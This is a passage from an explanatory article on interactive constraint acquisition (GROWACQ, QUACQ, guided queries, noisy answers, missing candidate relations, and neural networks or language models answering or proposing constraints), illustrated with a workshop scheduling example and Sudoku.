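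GROWACQ's early queries are short, and it needs fewer queries to find the variables at fault because there are fewer to search. It also worked well with candidate lists 50 times longer than usual. It saves queries only if the true network is fairly dense, because the shorter queries mainly reduce the number needed to find real constraints.

GROWACQ also leaves more computing time for choosing a good query. If the answer will be yes, the query should violate as many candidates as possible, because they will all be deleted. If the answer will be no, the query should violate few, so that the real constraint is easy to find. The ideal query violates many false candidates and no real ones, but the observer has to estimate which are real.

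Tsouros and colleagues estimate the probability P that a candidate is real from how often earlier candidates with the same relation turned out to be real. Finding a real constraint by testing such candidates individually would take about 1/P queries on average, compared with about log n by halving a refused assignment, where n is the number of variables. They therefore treat a candidate as probably real if 1/P is at most log n, which for 81 variables and base-2 logarithms means a probability of at least 16 percent. With six relations, a query gains 1 point for each probably false candidate it violates and loses 5 for each probably real one. Together with GROWACQ, this method reduced the number of queries by up to 60 percent compared with earlier methods.

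*Learning to Learn in Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (Tsouros, Berden and Guns, 2023) replaces the simple count with a classifier. The classifier trains on the candidate constraints that the user's answers have already settled, using features such as whether two variables are in the same row. After a few rows of Sudoku, it can predict that two cells in another row probably have to differ. These predictions affect only the choice of questions, so a wrong one may lead to extra queries but can't add a false constraint to the network.

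The experiments covered two kinds of Sudoku, exam timetabling, nurse rostering and a random network. On the four structured problems, the best classifier, a random forest, reduced the number of queries by an average of 52 percent compared with GROWACQ without guidance, and by 32 percent compared with the simple count. Users never waited more than two seconds. Extending the guidance to the partial queries reduced queries by another 10 percent on average, and by 22 percent for exam timetabling, bringing the largest total reduction to 72 percent. The guidance had no real benefit on the random network, which had no pattern to learn.

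The reductions of 60 and 72 percent can't be multiplied, because both include the benefit of guidance. Better guesses can't reduce the number of refusals below one per constraint. Going below 1,128 in the exam problem would require a different kind of question or candidate. For example, the observer could ask whether a rule for two exams also applies to every other pair. Tsouros and Stergiou point out that these generalization queries require more expertise from the user.

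### When people answer wrongly

All these guarantees assume that every answer is correct. If the manager mistakenly accepts (1, 2, 2) in the workshop example, the observer deletes x₂ ≠ x₃ and stops, because every candidate is settled. The learned network then allows packing on the day of painting, and no later question can reveal the mistake. If the manager instead wrongly refuses (1, 2, 3), the observer concludes that cutting and packing must be on the same day, which excludes half of the 12 acceptable schedules.

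A person who answers 99 percent of questions correctly will almost certainly make at least one mistake in 6,900 questions. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would still leave about two errors on average. Asking five times would give a 93 percent chance of no errors, but would require about 34,500 answers.

Repeating a question helps only if the errors in the answers are independent. A manager who has forgotten a rule will give the same wrong answer every time, so a second person or a record of past schedules would be a better check.

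In 2023, Tsouros and colleagues wrote that no interactive method could handle wrong answers, but they named two noise-tolerant methods that learn from existing examples. SEQACQ applies a statistical test to the evidence as it accumulates, and BAYESACQ trains a naive Bayes classifier and derives a constraint network from it. Statistical methods handle wrong answers better because they can weigh many examples together, while QUACQ permanently deletes a candidate constraint after one accepted assignment that violates it. With statistical methods, however, the observer no longer has a proof that the network is right.

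Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement*, use questions to correct rules that a system has wrongly inferred from past solutions. For example, if one person has always worked the early shift, the system can ask whether a rota that gives it to someone else is acceptable. They give each suspected constraint a score and update it after each answer. Their method also covers global constraints such as "all different".

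### When the true constraint is missing from the list

QUACQ's proof that it has finished also covers only the constraints on its list of candidates. Suppose the workshop has to cut before it paints, so the real rule is x₁ < x₂, but the list contains only "equal" and "different". The manager's answers to all five queries in the example would be the same. The observer would learn x₁ ≠ x₂ and have a proof that nothing on the list was missing, but the learned network would allow the workshop to paint on day 1 and cut on day 2.

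QUACQ can detect some gaps of this kind. If the manager refuses an assignment and no remaining candidate could explain the refusal, the algorithm reports a "collapse". QUACQ2 assumes that the list contains the true network, so it never collapses and always returns a network, even when the assumption is false.

One remedy is to include more relations. GROWACQ makes long lists manageable, and in a test on a logic puzzle, the number of queries QUACQ needed grew only logarithmically with the length of the list. Another remedy is to show the user some solutions of the finished network, even though the algorithm has already classified them. In the example, six of the 12 schedules that the network allows have painting before cutting. Three different schedules chosen at random would have a 91 percent chance of including at least one of these.

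If every constraint involves only two variables, an observer can learn the constraints without a list of candidate relations by using partial queries to test each pair of values for each pair of variables. This takes 27 queries for the workshop but 262,440 for a 9 × 9 Sudoku, and far more if a constraint can involve three or more variables. Learning an unknown constraint language therefore requires some assumption of regularity, for example that the same few relations recur throughout the problem.

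Regularity also helps with problems of different sizes. QUACQ's constraints refer to particular variables, so a network for a 9 × 9 Sudoku doesn't apply to a 16 × 16 one. COUNT-CP and similar methods can generalize from a small instance, so an observer could ask about a 4 × 4 Sudoku, which has only 56 constraints on pairs of cells. This would save many questions, but a small instance may not reveal every rule. For example, a hospital might require a senior nurse only on wards with more than ten patients, and questions about a smaller ward wouldn't reveal that requirement.

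### Neural networks and language models

When a machine answers the queries, the number of queries matters less than the time each one takes. *Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples* (2026) uses a neural network to answer queries and introduces FastCA, a learner that is not designed to minimize the number of queries. The paper reports that FastCA asked many more queries than QUACQ, MQUACQ and GROWACQ but generated each one much faster, so its total time was competitive.

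The three older algorithms were also more sensitive to the neural network's mistakes. Each question they ask depends on what they have already learned, so one wrong answer can affect many later steps. The network was reliable enough only after training on more than complete examples. Training on partial assignments helped somewhat, and training it to identify which variables made an assignment invalid helped more. Even then, the learned constraints describe how the network classifies assignments, so if it has learned a habit in the training examples as a rule, questioning it won't reveal the error.

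People can often say more than yes or no. If the manager answers, "You can't cut and paint on the same day", QUACQ2 can skip the search for both the variables and the relation. Language models make such answers easier to use, but they may interpret a remark wrongly or turn it into too broad a rule.

*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) addresses a similar problem for agents built on language models. Its method, TRACE, keeps proposed constraints in a tree and tests them before committing to any. One version checks only whether the feedback contradicts the constraints being tested. The other also uses constraints named in the feedback to decide what to test first. Without those named constraints, the agent may have to search blindly through a large set of candidates, as an observer would if the manager refused whole schedules without explanation.

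The same separation between proposing and testing would suit a scheduling problem. If the original list contains only "equal" and "different", a language model could suggest "cutting comes before painting". The manager could then be asked about a schedule with painting first, and the answer would show whether to keep the suggested constraint.
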